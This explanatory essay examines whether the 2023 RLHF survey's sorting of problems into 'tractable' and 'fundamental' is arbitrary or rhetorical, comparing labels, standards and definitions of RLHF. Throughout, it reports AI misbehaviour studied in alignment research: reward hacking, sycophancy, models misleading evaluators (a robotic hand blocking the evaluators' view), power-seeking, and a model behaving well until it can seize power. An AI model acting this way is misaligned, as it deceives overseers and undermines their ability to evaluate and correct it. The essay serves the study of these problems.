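# Is the line between fundamental and tractable limitations of RLHF arbitrary or rhetorical?

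## The 2023 survey that sorted RLHF's problems into tractable and fundamental

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems on people's judgements of their outputs. Developers apply it mainly to large language models, the systems behind chatbots, after a first round of training has taught the model to continue text from the internet. At that stage the model writes fluently but has no particular tendency to be useful or careful. Nobody knows how to write a formula for a good answer, but people can read two answers and pick the better one, and RLHF turns those choices into a training signal.

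By 2023, RLHF had become the main way of finishing a language model before release. OpenAI used it on GPT-4, Anthropic on Claude, Google on Bard and Meta on Llama 2-Chat. Casper, Davies and 30 colleagues noted in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) that such models still invented facts, leaked private information, flattered their users and gave way to jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's restrictions. Their survey, published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, lists 23 problems. It calls a problem "tractable" if better RLHF could address it and "fundamental" if the remedy has to come from some other method.

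One complaint about those two labels is that the line between them is arbitrary, and another is that it is rhetorical. Judging either complaint requires knowing how RLHF works, how the authors defined the line, and the reasons they gave for placing each problem where they did.

### How RLHF works

Casper and colleagues use "RLHF" for methods that collect human feedback, fit a reward model to it, and optimise a policy against that reward model. The reward model predicts how humans would rate an output. The policy is the model being trained, seen as a rule for choosing outputs.

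In the first step of RLHF for a chatbot, a base model trained on internet text produces pairs of conversations, and human evaluators mark the one they prefer in each pair. For example, if a user asks what to do about a child's fever, one version might give clear advice and mention when to call a doctor while the other rambles, and the evaluator would pick the first. Many such choices make up the dataset.

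Evaluators cannot rate every output that the policy will try out during training, so in the second step developers train the reward model to stand in for them. It takes an output and returns a number. Training adjusts the reward model *r* to make this quantity as small as possible:

Loss(*r*) = Σᵢ ℓ( *r*(*x*ᵢ), *y*ᵢ ) + regulariser

Here *x*ᵢ is an example (a pair of conversations), *y*ᵢ is the human's choice, and ℓ measures how badly the reward model's scores fit that choice. The regulariser is an extra term that discourages overly complex fits. The common version for paired comparisons converts the difference between the two scores into a predicted probability. If the clear answer scores 2 and the rambling one 0, the model predicts an 88% chance that a human prefers the clear answer. The loss is then about 0.13 if the human did prefer it and about 2.13 if the human chose the other. Training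 adjusts the scores to lower the total.

The third step is the reinforcement learning proper. The policy π generates outputs, the reward model scores them, and training adjusts the policy to make the average score as large as possible:

Reward(π) = average, over outputs *x* drawn from π, of [ *r*(*x*) + regulariser ]

The regulariser in this second formula is usually a penalty that grows as the policy moves away from the base model. Without it, language models often learn to produce nonsense that scores well. Developers then repeat the cycle with fresh feedback on the new policy's outputs.

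RLHF is attractive because judging is easier than demonstrating, and far easier than writing a reward function by hand. The second formula shows its weakness: the policy maximises *r*, which is a prediction of human approval. That prediction can be wrong, and people can approve of things that are bad for them.

The formulas also idealise by assuming a single human whose wishes fit some reward function and whose feedback depends only on the example and random noise. Appendix A replaces this picture with one that includes a distribution of humans, a context that affects each judgement, and a separate term for how much of the situation the evaluator sees. Several of the 23 problems are cases where the idealised picture fails.

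### The definition, and the footnote to it

The survey groups its problems by stage: ten concern feedback, five the reward model, six the policy, and two arise from training the reward model and the policy together. The labels "fundamental" and "tractable" don't follow these groups. The survey defines fundamental challenges as those so deep that solving them would take "a method that is no longer a form of RLHF", and tractable ones as those that developers could reasonably address within RLHF by improving how they do it.

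So the labels describe whether a problem's remedy lies within RLHF or outside it, not how important or difficult the problem is. A tractable problem may be serious and stay unsolved for decades, while a fundamental one may be minor. The distinction therefore depends on where RLHF ends. The survey's definition of RLHF settles part of that boundary by excluding methods that train the policy on people's written comments without a reward model in between.

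Casper and colleagues qualify their definition in a footnote: "This distinction is soft, and some categories of challenges are marginal". Their example is the simple mistakes evaluators make because they are tired, hurried or bored. They class this problem as tractable because it is "clearly addressable despite not being possible to eliminate entirely". They also hedge in the main text, describing some problems as "relatively" tractable and others as "more" fundamental. They are firmer in the introduction, where they say that fundamental limitations *must* be dealt with through other approaches to alignment (the project of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend).

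### The reason given for each label

The authors briefly justify every label in Appendix B of the survey, often in a single sentence. They label 13 problems tractable and 10 fundamental, and call 5 of the 23 marginal. The table follows the survey's order.

| Problem | Label | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| Finding representative evaluators and getting good feedback from them | Tractable | Better selection and training of evaluators |
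| Evaluators with harmful biases and opinions | Tractable | Better selection and training of evaluators |
| Evaluators who poison the data | Tractable | Better selection and quality assurance |
| Simple mistakes by evaluators | Tractable (marginal) | Mistakes never vanish, but better working conditions and quality checks address them |
| Evaluators who see only part of the situation | Tractable | Developers can show them everything the policy observes |
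| Tasks too difficult for humans to evaluate | Fundamental | Human cognition has limits; a solution would no longer use feedback as RLHF does |
| Humans whom a model can mislead | Fundamental | No one can fully overcome human fallibility, least of all under optimisation pressure |
| Biases from data collection | Tractable | Better data curation |
| Cost against quality of feedback | Fundamental | Diverse, high-quality examples take more effort |
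| Richness against efficiency of feedback | Fundamental | Richer annotations take more effort |
| One person's values as a reward function | Fundamental (marginal) | Better modelling helps, but perfect modelling of context is intractable, and a reward may be the wrong form for values |
| One reward function for a diverse society | Fundamental | "Trivial": a limitation of AI alignment itself |
| Reward models that generalise badly from correct data | Fundamental (marginal) | Better sampling helps, but a finite sample cannot perfectly represent an infinite range of cases, and deployment always differs from training |
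| Reward hacking | Fundamental | An imperfect reward model always leaves it possible |
| Difficulty and expense of evaluating reward models | Tractable | Thorough and expensive evaluations |
| Difficulty of optimising policies | Tractable | Advances in reinforcement learning |
| Policies that adversaries can exploit | Tractable (marginal) | Certified robustness has proved intractable in practice, but robust optimisation can address the problem |
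| Policies that fail in deployment despite correct rewards | Fundamental (marginal) | The same reason as for reward models that generalise badly |
| Power-seeking by optimal agents | Fundamental | Power is useful for almost any goal |
| Biases from the pretrained model | Tractable | Better base models |
| Mode collapse (loss of variety in outputs) | Tractable | Training that matches a target distribution where developers want one |
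| Shifts in the data from joint training | Tractable | Synchronous learning or other strategies |
| Efficiency against overfitting by the policy | Tractable | Better training methodology |

At least one version of the survey's main text classifies reward models' poor generalisation as "tractable", which would make the count 14 to 9.

In the last column, each problem rated tractable is rated that way because there is something developers could do better. Some of these remedies are concrete. One problem is that evaluators may see only part of a situation. In the survey's example, a robotic hand trained on feedback from flat images learned to place itself between the evaluators' viewpoint and an object instead of reaching for the object. The evaluators could not tell the difference, but an evaluator with a fuller view could. Other remedies come closer to restating the aim. Advances in reinforcement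 learning would help with the difficulty of reinforcement learning, but that is no evidence that the advances are coming.

The reasons for calling a problem "fundamental" are more varied, and two concern human limits. Casper and colleagues cite an experiment by Saunders and co-workers in which people with unlimited time to check a model's summaries missed over half of the critical errors. If people do this badly on summaries, their feedback on systems more capable than any human should be worse, and their errors would be hard to model because no one knows what they look like. The related problem is that training can give models an incentive to mislead people. It rewards whatever evaluators approve of, so it rewards confident errors and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy) whenever these win approval.

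Two more limitations arise because long conversations and detailed annotations take effort, and budgets are finite. The survey gives an example of the information lost when feedback is simplified to save effort. Suppose an evaluator always rates actions of type A as worth 1. The evaluator rates actions of type B as worth 10 in 40% of cases, but overlooks their value in the other 60% and rates them as worth 0. B averages 4, but A wins 60% of comparisons, so a reward model trained on comparisons learns to prefer A. Asking for scores instead would recover the missing information, but it would take more effort and evaluators would be less consistent with each other.

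A third group concerns what a reward function can represent. People's preferences change with context and over time, and some researchers doubt the reward hypothesis, the assumption that a single number to be maximised can capture a person's goals. Disagreement between people is a plainer problem. In the studies the survey cites, annotators agreed with one another, or with the researchers, in 63% to 77% of cases. Standard practice treats the disagreements as noise, so the majority's view becomes the reward.

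The remaining fundamental problems come from learning and optimisation. A policy or reward model learns from a finite sample and is then used on cases outside it. Strong optimisation of an imperfect measure leads to reward hacking, where a model scores well on the measured reward but fails at what the reward was meant to stand for. The entry on power-seeking is the shortest and says only that power is useful to agents. The main text gives the example of a question-answering model that has an incentive to steer people away from topics on which it would score badly.

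These arguments differ a good deal in strength. The claim about finite samples is mathematical. The claim that human fallibility cannot be overcome is empirical, though hardly anyone would deny it when it is put that way. The claims about cost hold for any finite budget, so they do not show by themselves how much harm the trade-off does.

### What the authors wanted the labels to do

Casper and colleagues recommend a different response to each type of problem. Technical progress is possible on tractable problems, which they call "a cause for concerted work and optimism". They say developers should either avoid fundamental problems by not using RLHF or compensate for them with other safety measures. They add that better methodology can ease some fundamental problems, though RLHF cannot fully solve them.

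"Compensate" here means defence in depth, or using several imperfect safeguards that cover one another's gaps. The survey's candidates include training against hostile inputs, independent audits, and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model). But the survey cautions that many of the problems are not unique to RLHF, so it may be hard to find safeguards that fail independently of it. It also calls for companies to disclose how they chose their evaluators, what kind of feedback they collected, how they modelled disagreement and what their evaluations found, so that outsiders can judge the remaining risk.

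In a summary of the survey for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, Casper (2023) repeated that some problems "cannot fully be solved and instead must be avoided or compensated for" with other approaches. He recalled that Paul Christiano, first author of the 2017 paper that prototyped RLHF, had described it as a "basic solution" that would make it easier to work on harder alignment problems. Casper warned that relying on RLHF in high-stakes settings without further safeguards would risk doubling down on outdated methods. He also said he was increasingly unsure whether its use in deployed models was a sign of health in a field concerned with safety.

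The labels are therefore meant to guide effort, and a wrong label could misdirect it. People may abandon a workable method or build safeguards they do not need if a problem marked fundamental could be solved with better RLHF. If a problem marked tractable cannot be solved that way, developers may keep refining their training while the failure stays in the product.

### The two objections

The first objection is that the sorting is arbitrary. Whether a problem counts as fundamental depends on how much it must be reduced to count as solved, which methods still count as RLHF, which alternatives RLHF is compared with, and what future techniques are expected to achieve. The survey's definition doesn't settle any of these precisely, so two people could agree on every fact about RLHF and still classify its problems differently. The second objection is that the labels are rhetorical. On this view,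 "fundamental" helps people who want other methods and stricter oversight, "tractable" helps people who want to continue with RLHF, and both labels persuade readers of more than the evidence supports. Either objection could be right without the other, since people can draw an arbitrary line in good faith or use a well-founded one to promote a cause.

Very few texts criticize the distinction by name. Most of the critical material comes from the survey's own hedges, exchanges on internet forums, and technical papers about single limitations that don't discuss the labels. Some of the doubt comes from people who were also cataloguing RLHF's problems. *Compendium of problems with RLHF*, a forum post, opens with its writer's admission that its list is "not the best organization of sub-problems". The writer wanted to reduce it to two or three main problems but was too confused to do so. No one appears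 to have made either objection in full against the survey, so the complete versions are reconstructions from these sources.

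## Whether the survey applied one standard throughout

People who call a line "arbitrary" may mean any of four things. Suppose, for example, that an insurance assessor sorts damaged cars into repairable ones and write-offs.

- **The boundary may be blurred.** A car with a scratched door is repairable and a car that has burned down to its frame is a write-off, but some cars fall in between, and two competent assessors could disagree about them.
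- **A parameter may be unstated.** "Repairable" means little until someone says what condition the car has to reach. An assessor who wants it safe to drive will keep many cars that an assessor who wants it as good as new will scrap.
- **The assessor may apply the standard unevenly.** If two cars have the same bent frame and she repairs one and scraps the other, one of her labels is wrong by her own standard.
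- **There may be no fact of the matter.** Two assessors might agree on the damage, the cost and the required condition, and still find that nothing about the car settles which group it belongs in.

A blurred boundary does not by itself make a distinction arbitrary, because hard cases don't change how clear ones should be classified. Casper and colleagues therefore concede little by calling their distinction "soft", provided that it has clear cases. The other three charges are more serious.

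### Similar reasons, different labels

The charge that the survey applied its standard unevenly is the easiest to test, because problems it labels for the same kind of reason should have the same label. No critic appears to have published this comparison, so this section reconstructs the argument from the survey's wording.

Casper and colleagues label the mistakes of tired or hurried evaluators tractable, although such mistakes "can never fully be overcome". They label reward models that generalise badly fundamental, although better sampling "can and should" reduce that problem. Each entry in Appendix B gives a remedy that helps and a reason why it can't fully solve the problem. In both of these cases the label matches whichever point comes last, which is the remedy in the entry on mistakes and the reason it falls short in the entry on reward models.

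The limit on finite samples is mathematical, but it doesn't show how much error remains, and a large, well-chosen sample may leave very little. "Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback" also calls it fundamental that models can mislead people, though that limit isn't mathematical.

A second pair of limitations concerns unfamiliar inputs. Casper and colleagues call a policy's vulnerability to adversaries tractable, although they note that certified robustness (a guarantee that no attack of a specified kind will succeed) had proved intractable in practice. They call it fundamental that a policy can fail in deployment because real use differs from training. But adversarial inputs are one way real use differs from training, and they use such inputs as their example of this shift when they discuss safeguards.

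This special case looks harder than the general problem, because an attacker searches for the inputs on which the policy does worst, while ordinary users find them only by chance. The survey's evidence supports this. Even policies that outperform humans can fail catastrophically against opponents designed to exploit them, and many attacks require only the ability to query the model.

Both problems in the third pair involve expense. Evaluating a reward model is difficult and expensive. The authors call this problem tractable, and Appendix B recommends thorough and expensive evaluations as the remedy. Collecting good feedback is also expensive, but the authors treat that expense as the reason the problem is fundamental. They might reply that collecting feedback involves a trade-off that no budget can remove, whereas a developer can pay for an evaluation. But a developer who pays for an evaluation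 has less to spend on everything else, which is also a trade-off.

Money may not be enough to fix the evaluation of reward models either. Developers usually don't know the true reward function, so they can't compare a reward model with it. Instead, they train a policy on the reward model and ask people to judge the results. Because human approval is then both the training signal and the test, evaluators may well miss the same errors they missed during training.

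### Two standards in one definition

The labels are uneven because the survey's definition uses two different verbs. A problem is fundamental if RLHF cannot *overcome* it, and tractable if developers can *address* it within RLHF. Developers can address many problems without ever overcoming them, including simple mistakes and reward models that generalise badly, so these problems fit both labels.

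The survey's discussion section confirms the stricter reading for fundamental problems, that RLHF cannot fully solve them. The matching sentence in Section 3 and Appendix B is missing the word "not", evidently by mistake, so it reads as if RLHF could fully address them. The footnote on simple mistakes applies a lower standard, since it allows for some mistakes to remain.

The unstated parameter is therefore the standard for counting a problem as solved. Developers might have to eliminate the problem, or only reduce it to an acceptable level. The table sorts six problems from the survey under each standard, using the survey's reasons.

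| Problem | Survey's label | If RLHF must eliminate it | If RLHF must reduce it to an acceptable level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple mistakes by evaluators | Tractable | **Fundamental**: some mistakes always remain | Tractable: quality checks can make them rare |
| Evaluators who see only part of the situation | Tractable | Tractable: developers can show them everything the policy observes | Tractable |
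| Policies that adversaries can exploit | Tractable | **Fundamental**: no practical guarantee exists | Tractable, where the stakes allow a few successful attacks |
| Reward models that generalise badly | Fundamental | Fundamental: a finite sample never covers every case | **Tractable**: better sampling reduces the errors |
| One reward function for a diverse society | Fundamental | Fundamental: conflicting wishes cannot all prevail | **Tractable**, where people accept the compromise |
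| Tasks too difficult for humans to evaluate | Fundamental | Fundamental | Fundamental: people cannot tell how large the remaining errors are |

The labels in bold differ from the survey's. Applying either standard consistently would change two of the six labels, a different two in each case. Only the evaluators' limited view and the tasks beyond human judgement keep their labels under both standards.

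These six problems are not a random sample, and three of them are among those the survey calls marginal. But applying one standard to the full list would probably have a larger effect. If RLHF had to eliminate every problem, most of the 13 tractable ones would become fundamental, since better recruitment, data curation and base models reduce bias without eliminating it. If RLHF only had to reduce each problem to an acceptable level, six of the ten fundamental ones could become tractable: the two trade-offs over feedback, the two problems of representing people's values, and the two of poor generalisation. Tasks too difficult to evaluate, people whom a model can mislead, reward hacking and power-seeking would remain fundamental.

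The problem of a diverse society is the most telling case, because the survey doesn't call it marginal and introduces the lower standard itself. The survey observes that democracies generally fail to align diverse preferences, yet tend to be more acceptable than less democratic systems. It recommends studying whether RLHF's way of combining preferences is acceptable in the same sense.

Some research aims at that lower standard. An ordinary reward model gives each output a single score, but *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) introduces a method that estimates a distribution of possible scores. Suppose half of a chatbot's users would give one answer 10 points and the other half 0, while everyone would give a second answer 5. Both answers average 5, but the distributions show that the first divides people. In experiments on chatbots, the researchers found that their method detected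 hidden context (influences on people's choices that the data leave out) and significantly reduced the models' vulnerability to jailbreaks. They describe it as a step towards mitigating the problem. The method doesn't resolve the conflict of values, because someone still has to decide which answer a divided public should get.

The verdict on the cost of feedback also depends on the standard. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who wrote *Compendium of problems with RLHF* and later co-authored the survey, estimated that the feedback data for ChatGPT had cost about $1 million. He considered this "not currently a significant problem" because the sum was low for OpenAI, although he warned that the cost could become prohibitive for more advanced systems. In the comments on *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of RLHF*, a forum post presenting the survey, one of the survey's authors wrote that the team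 had paid attention to Segerie's list when designing the paper. His judgement is compatible with the survey's label because he was asking whether a company could afford the feedback, while the label means that the cost will never disappear.

Whether a failure rate is acceptable depends partly on values. One failure in 10,000 conversations may be fine for a program that writes birthday verses, but at the same rate, a service that answers 10 million medical questions a day would fail 1,000 times. Two people could therefore agree on the failure rate and disagree about whether the developers had solved the problem.

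The comparison of labels supports the charges that the survey left a parameter unstated and applied its standard unevenly, but it gives little support to the claim that the sorting can only be a matter of taste. Once people fix a tolerable failure rate and the methods developers may use, whether RLHF can reach that rate is a factual question, even if nobody knows the answer yet.

### Never "solved", and useful all the same

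Nathan Lambert, who gave feedback on the survey, separates the two standards. In his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, he argues that reinforcement learning developed in settings with stable rewards, where a given action in a given situation earned a fixed number. Human preferences drift, and they can shift even while one person is labelling a long series of examples. The layout of the choices on a screen also affects them.

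Lambert's main theoretical objection is to reducing preferences to a single number. In 1947, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that if a person's preferences satisfy a few conditions, one numerical function can represent them, and choosing rationally means maximising its expected value. One condition is transitivity, which means that someone who prefers A to B and B to C must also prefer A to C. Lambert argues in *Lecture 8* of his course that essentially none of the conditions hold in RLHF. A reward model combines helpfulness, honesty, tone, length and taste into one score, along with the annotator's culture and the effects of the interface. He writes that optimising hard against that score is "impossible to ever do perfectly".

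He does not conclude that developers should give up on RLHF. According to the publisher's summary of his chapter in Manning's *The Nature of Preferences*, RLHF will never be fully "solved" but can still be useful. In practice, developers use it for more manageable problems of style and performance, without trying to resolve the full complexity of human values.

His position also exposes a difficulty with requiring developers to eliminate a problem before it counts as solved. Lambert asked two chatbots for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish, and he invites readers to decide which poem is better. Unlike a question about who is president, this choice has no agreed answer, so we can't count errors or say what a system without errors would do. It is therefore unclear what developers would have to reduce to nothing.

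Lambert also uses the word "fundamental" in his chapter on over-optimisation. He writes that too much RLHF can make models worse because of "fundamental limitations in the RLHF problem setup", as well as measurement tools and trade-offs. In this sense, a fundamental limitation can be a lasting feature of RLHF even if developers keep it under control using methods within RLHF.

Casper and colleagues call for other safeguards where RLHF can't fully solve a problem. But by their own account, RLHF can't fully solve the problem of tired evaluators either, and the mistakes that remain could also require safeguards. How much a developer needs those safeguards depends on how harmful the remaining failures are, which neither "fundamental" nor "tractable" indicates.

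### One failure under several headings

Even with a fixed standard, the label can depend on how someone describes a problem. Casper and colleagues mention sycophancy under three headings. One is evaluators with harmful biases, which they classify as a tractable problem, and there they describe models that pander to those biases. They add that sycophancy can worsen as models grow, and that RLHF has not solved it and can amplify it. They say its causes remain unclear because models also show it before RLHF.

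The survey mentions sycophancy again under the problem that models can mislead humans, and once more as an example of power-seeking. It calls both problems fundamental. Segerie had listed sycophancy under instrumental convergence, the tendency of agents with different goals to pursue the same means, such as power or their own survival. A developer with a flattering chatbot, like OpenAI in the April 2025 case that Lambert recounts in *Lecture 9*, could therefore find the failure labeled either tractable or fundamental. If it is tractable, the remedy is to choose and train evaluators better, but if it is fundamental, better RLHF will not be enough.

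Casper and colleagues also place unfounded confidence under two problems, one fundamental and one tractable. They mention it under the fundamental problem as a way in which models mislead evaluators. Under the tractable problem, they trace it to the base model: if confident text is usually correct in that model, the reward model learns to favour confidence, and training then reinforces it. The remedy for this problem is a better base model.

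One possible defense of the survey is that its headings name causes, while sycophancy and overconfidence are symptoms. Fever can come from an infection that antibiotics cure or from one that they don't, so a doctor can correctly list it under both. This defense is good as long as someone can tell the causes apart, which may be hard with feedback data. One evaluator may approve of a flattering answer because he shares its bias, and another because the flattery fooled her, but the data would record the same approval for both.

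Some headings also overlap because one is broader than another. "Tired evaluators overlook errors" describes a tractable problem, but it falls within "people are fallible," which describes a fundamental one. Casper and colleagues cite people who missed security flaws in code written with AI assistants as evidence that some tasks are too difficult to evaluate. The same oversight could count as a simple mistake, or even as a limited view, since Casper and colleagues note that an evaluator with all the information may lack the time or attention to use it. A narrow description tends to suggest a remedy, while a broad one also covers the errors that remain after every remedy has been applied.

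### Could optimisation pressure explain the labels?

Casper and colleagues can reply to some of this by pointing to the cases they call marginal, which include three of the four problems whose labels change in the table. Without the five marginal problems, 11 tractable and 7 fundamental ones remain.

But a case should count as marginal only if a small change in the standard would reclassify it, and there is a large gap between eliminating a problem and making it tolerable. The survey also doesn't explain why it classed two marginal problems as tractable and three as fundamental. The remaining 18 include the problem of a diverse society and the two problems about expense, so the standard is uneven beyond the cases that the survey flagged.

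A stronger defence would find a principle behind the labels. Perhaps a problem is fundamental when optimisation pressure works against the fix, so that training the policy keeps undoing what developers repair. No one seems to have defended the survey this way, but the survey itself comes close when it says that human fallibility is especially hard to overcome "against optimization pressure from the learned policy".

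The principle does capture a real difference between kinds of error. Suppose each evaluator independently misjudges an example 20% of the time. A majority vote among five evaluators is then wrong only about 6% of the time, and more evaluators would lower that further. But if all the evaluators share a misconception, adding more doesn't help, and a policy that maximises approval will tend to produce outputs that exploit it. Segerie's list quotes a claim that human raters' errors are of this second kind, systematic and predictable. The survey reports a study in which reward hacking became more likely as agents became more capable.

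On this view, tired evaluators are a tractable problem because their mistakes are mostly random, while misled evaluators are a fundamental one because the policy learns to exploit their weaknesses. This distinction is imperfect, since the survey notes that simple mistakes can also be correlated, for example when asking annotators to choose text that satisfies certain rules leads them to prefer evasive answers.

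The principle fits several other labels. Reward hacking is optimisation against an imperfect measure. Power-seeking comes from the pursuit of reward, and a reward model that generalises badly has errors that the policy can exploit. The principle also fits the case of the robotic hand that exploited the evaluators' limited view. Training produced the trick, but a fuller view would have exposed it, and further training could not have hidden it again in the same way.

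A standard based on optimisation pressure fits the rest of the list less well, because four of the fundamental problems don't depend on it. Good feedback costs money and detailed feedback takes effort, however hard developers train the policy. People disagree about values whether or not anyone trains a model on their choices. A policy that learned from perfectly correct rewards can still fail in deployment because it meets new situations.

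The principle also fails to explain why the survey classes two of the problems as tractable. One is overfitting by the policy. During training, the policy moves towards outputs that the reward model judges inaccurately. Developers collect new feedback to correct the reward model on those outputs, but the policy can then move towards others that it misjudges. This is very close to reward hacking, which the survey calls fundamental, and it cites the same study by Gao and co-workers on both problems.

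The survey classifies the data shifts that arise when developers train the policy and the reward model together as tractable, even though this training works directly against fixing them. Features that the reward model overrates become more common in the feedback data, and features that it underrates disappear. Once the policy stops producing alternatives, evaluators have nothing better to choose, so their feedback can hardly correct the error.

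The principle therefore conflicts with at least six of the 23 labels. Someone could still adopt it as a better way to sort RLHF's problems, but then reward hacking and overfitting would have to get the same label, and the cost of feedback would no longer count as fundamental.

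## How the label depends on what counts as RLHF

Two people who agree on how much a problem must be reduced can still label it differently, because they may disagree about which fixes count as RLHF. Suppose a developer gives her evaluators an AI assistant that points out possible errors, and they stop missing errors. Both people could agree on what she did and how well it worked. But the one who thinks she improved her RLHF would call the problem of tasks too difficult to evaluate tractable, while the one who thinks she replaced RLHF with something else would call it fundamental.

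A critic could turn this into a general argument, though no one seems to have published it in this form:

1. A problem is fundamental if overcoming it takes a method that is no longer RLHF.
2. Where RLHF ends is a matter of convention.
3. So people can change a problem's label by moving the edge of RLHF, without learning anything new about the problem.

The first premise is the survey's own definition, so a defender of the survey has to accept it. But the conclusion doesn't follow from the two premises alone. If no known method could stop models from misleading people, that problem would stay fundamental however broadly RLHF were defined. So the argument also needs a method that would overcome the problem and that counts as RLHF under some definitions but not others.

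A defender of the distinction can therefore argue that the boundary of RLHF is more than a convention, which depends on whether anything besides habit separates RLHF from similar methods. They can also argue that those methods don't work, which depends on the evidence about each one.

Narrowing the definition of RLHF also changes the labels. If RLHF covered only evaluators who see the output alone, giving them a fuller view of the robotic hand would count as a new method. The problem that evaluators see only part of the situation would then be fundamental, even though adding a camera would fix it.

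### Narrow and broad RLHF

People were arguing about what counts as RLHF before the survey appeared. In December 2022, the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris complained in *Trying to disambiguate different questions about whether RLHF is "good"* (2022) that conversations about whether RLHF was promising were "pretty muddled". He thought people were conflating about ten different questions, and he tried to answer them separately.

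Shlegeris thought that trying to build a powerful and safe AI system using RLHF with feedback from unaided humans would probably go badly. People's feedback can't select for good actions when they can't tell which actions are good, and it selects for deceiving them when they misjudge an action. Even with perfect feedback, a model could behave well until it had a chance to seize power.

He also thought RLHF "broadly construed", meaning fine-tuning a pretrained model on an overseer's evaluations of its behavior, could be part of a workable plan. In the best plans he knew of, the overseers were humans assisted by AI and other software, and the model was trained partly on inputs that a team had picked to make it misbehave. He thought a good plan would probably use RLHF in this sense, but he wouldn't call it an alignment technique. He compared it to backpropagation, the procedure for working out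 how to adjust a neural network's weights.

Shlegeris wondered in passing whether it was unreasonable to use "RLHF" for training on any overseer's feedback, and added that he didn't "really care about the terminology". His choice of term mattered little because he described each plan before judging it, so a reader who disliked the term could still see which plan he meant. The definition matters more in the survey, where whether a problem is labeled fundamental or tractable depends on what "RLHF" covers.

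The researcher davidad commented on Shlegeris's post that most of its reasoning went to questions with obvious answers. He answered "Of course not" to whether RLHF, narrowly construed, was enough for alignment, and "Of course yes" to whether RLHF, very broadly construed, was useful. He thought people who asked whether RLHF was promising probably meant something in between, namely whether researchers should work on schemes that use RLHF as a building block. Shlegeris had called such work promising but had given little direct argument for it, and davidad worried that careful answers to the easy questions would make that claim more persuasive than it ought to be.

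Shlegeris replied that he hadn't intended a "motte and bailey", which means defending a modest claim and then treating a bolder one as established. He maintained that people "really do conflate these questions" and that some of his other answers were controversial too.

The phrase "fundamental limitation of RLHF" can cause the same confusion. Someone may accept that a limitation is fundamental because unaided evaluators obviously can't judge everything, and then apply it to schemes designed to help those evaluators. Casper and colleagues chose a definition between Shlegeris's narrow and broad senses. It requires human evaluations and a reward model but doesn't require the humans to work unaided, so it counts many of the disputed methods as RLHF.

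The step in which developers optimise the policy is another part of the boundary of RLHF. In the same thread, Davidad argued that filtering was safer than reinforcement learning. A developer who filters generates many outputs and keeps those that score well, without changing the model. In ordinary text, answers that look well reasoned also tend to be coherent, and filtering preserves that connection. Reinforcement learning, he argued, puts pressure on the model to produce answers that look well reasoned but aren't coherent.

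Shlegeris wasn't sure. With the usual penalty for moving away from the base model, reinforcement learning should in theory end with these probabilities:

new probability of *x* ∝ base probability of *x* × exp( *r*(*x*) / β )

Here *r*(*x*) is the score of output *x*, and a larger β means a stronger penalty. The formula reweights outputs the base model already produces, so Shlegeris saw no general reason to expect more reward hacking from it than from picking the best of many outputs.

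Another commenter, LawrenceC, described a case in which the two methods differ. A base model produces a million ordinary sentences and one adversarial sentence, all equally often. The ordinary sentences have scores spread evenly from 0 to 100, but the reward model wrongly scores the adversarial one at 100,000. Keeping only sentences above 99 leaves about 10,000 ordinary ones, so the bad sentence turns up about once in 10,000 draws. Reinforcement learning needs a β of about 7,200 to hold the bad sentence to even half of all outputs. At that strength, the best ordinary sentence is only about 1.4% more likely than the worst, so the model has learned almost nothing about quality.

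The survey doesn't make clear whether filtering counts as RLHF. In their introduction, Casper and colleagues require only that developers optimise the system to produce outputs the reward model favours, but in their description of the steps they specify reinforcement learning. They call reward hacking fundamental because it will always be possible "from RL". A developer who filters could say that this reason doesn't apply to her, but she would still get the bad sentence once in 10,000 draws. Under a strict standard she hasn't overcome the problem, so it makes little difference whether filtering counts as RLHF.

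Segerie took up davidad's division six weeks later. *Compendium of problems with RLHF* separates "Vanilla-RLHF", the narrow use behind ChatGPT, from "Broadly-Construed-RLHF", the use of RLHF as a building block. Segerie listed problems with the vanilla kind that the broad kind should aim to address. For fundamental problems, the survey instead recommends avoiding RLHF or adding other safeguards. The same shortcoming could therefore lead a reader of the compendium to extend RLHF and a reader of the survey to look outside it.

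Segerie also sorted problems partly by what would happen as models grew. He thought ordinary failures, mode collapse and the need for a penalty might disappear with larger models, although he wasn't confident about the ordinary failures. He expected the incentives that reinforcement learning creates, such as the one to deceive, to matter more in future. This way of sorting has the advantage over the survey's that it doesn't depend on what counts as RLHF, but it relies on forecasts.

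### Methods near the edge

The table checks six methods against the survey's definition of RLHF, which has three parts: human evaluation, a reward model and optimisation. A method that overcomes a problem in the last column shows that the survey was wrong to call that problem fundamental, but only if the method meets the definition.

| Method | Inside the survey's definition? | Fundamental problems it might overcome |
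|---|---|---|
| Human evaluators with AI assistance | Yes | Tasks too difficult to evaluate; misled evaluators |
| Recursive reward modelling | Yes, in every round | Tasks too difficult to evaluate |
| Debate | Only if a reward model learns from the judges' verdicts | Tasks too difficult to evaluate; misled evaluators |
| AI feedback from written principles | Not if "evaluations from humans" is literal | Both trade-offs over feedback; tasks too difficult to evaluate; misled evaluators |
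| Direct preference optimisation | No: it has no separate reward model | Badly generalising reward models, but only in name |
| Rewards from automatic checks | No: it keeps only the optimisation | Both trade-offs over feedback, difficult tasks and misled evaluators, where a program can check the answer |

**Assisted evaluators.** When an AI assistant points out errors, a person still makes the judgement, so all three parts of the definition are met. In Appendix A, Casper and colleagues even allow for evaluators who see more than the model's output, for example through interpretability tools. Yet they call the problem of difficult tasks fundamental because a solution would stop using human feedback "in the way that RLHF does", which suggests a narrower idea of RLHF than their definition. They also cite Saunders and co-workers both as evidence that people miss errors and as an example of AI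 systems that help produce feedback.

In recursive reward modelling, developers use RLHF to train AI helpers, which then help people evaluate a more capable system, and so on. Each round has the three parts, so the definition covers it. In debate, two AI systems argue for different answers and a human judges between them. This counts as RLHF if developers fit a reward model to the judges' verdicts, but not if they use each verdict directly as the reward, even though the judge may have heard the same arguments and reached the same decision.

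Casper and colleagues discuss debate and recursive reward modelling under AI-assisted feedback, as ways to address RLHF's problems. In a footnote, they report that Christiano gave both as examples of the harder alignment work that basic RLHF was supposed to make easier. Their text therefore supports treating the two methods either as extensions of RLHF or as successors to it.

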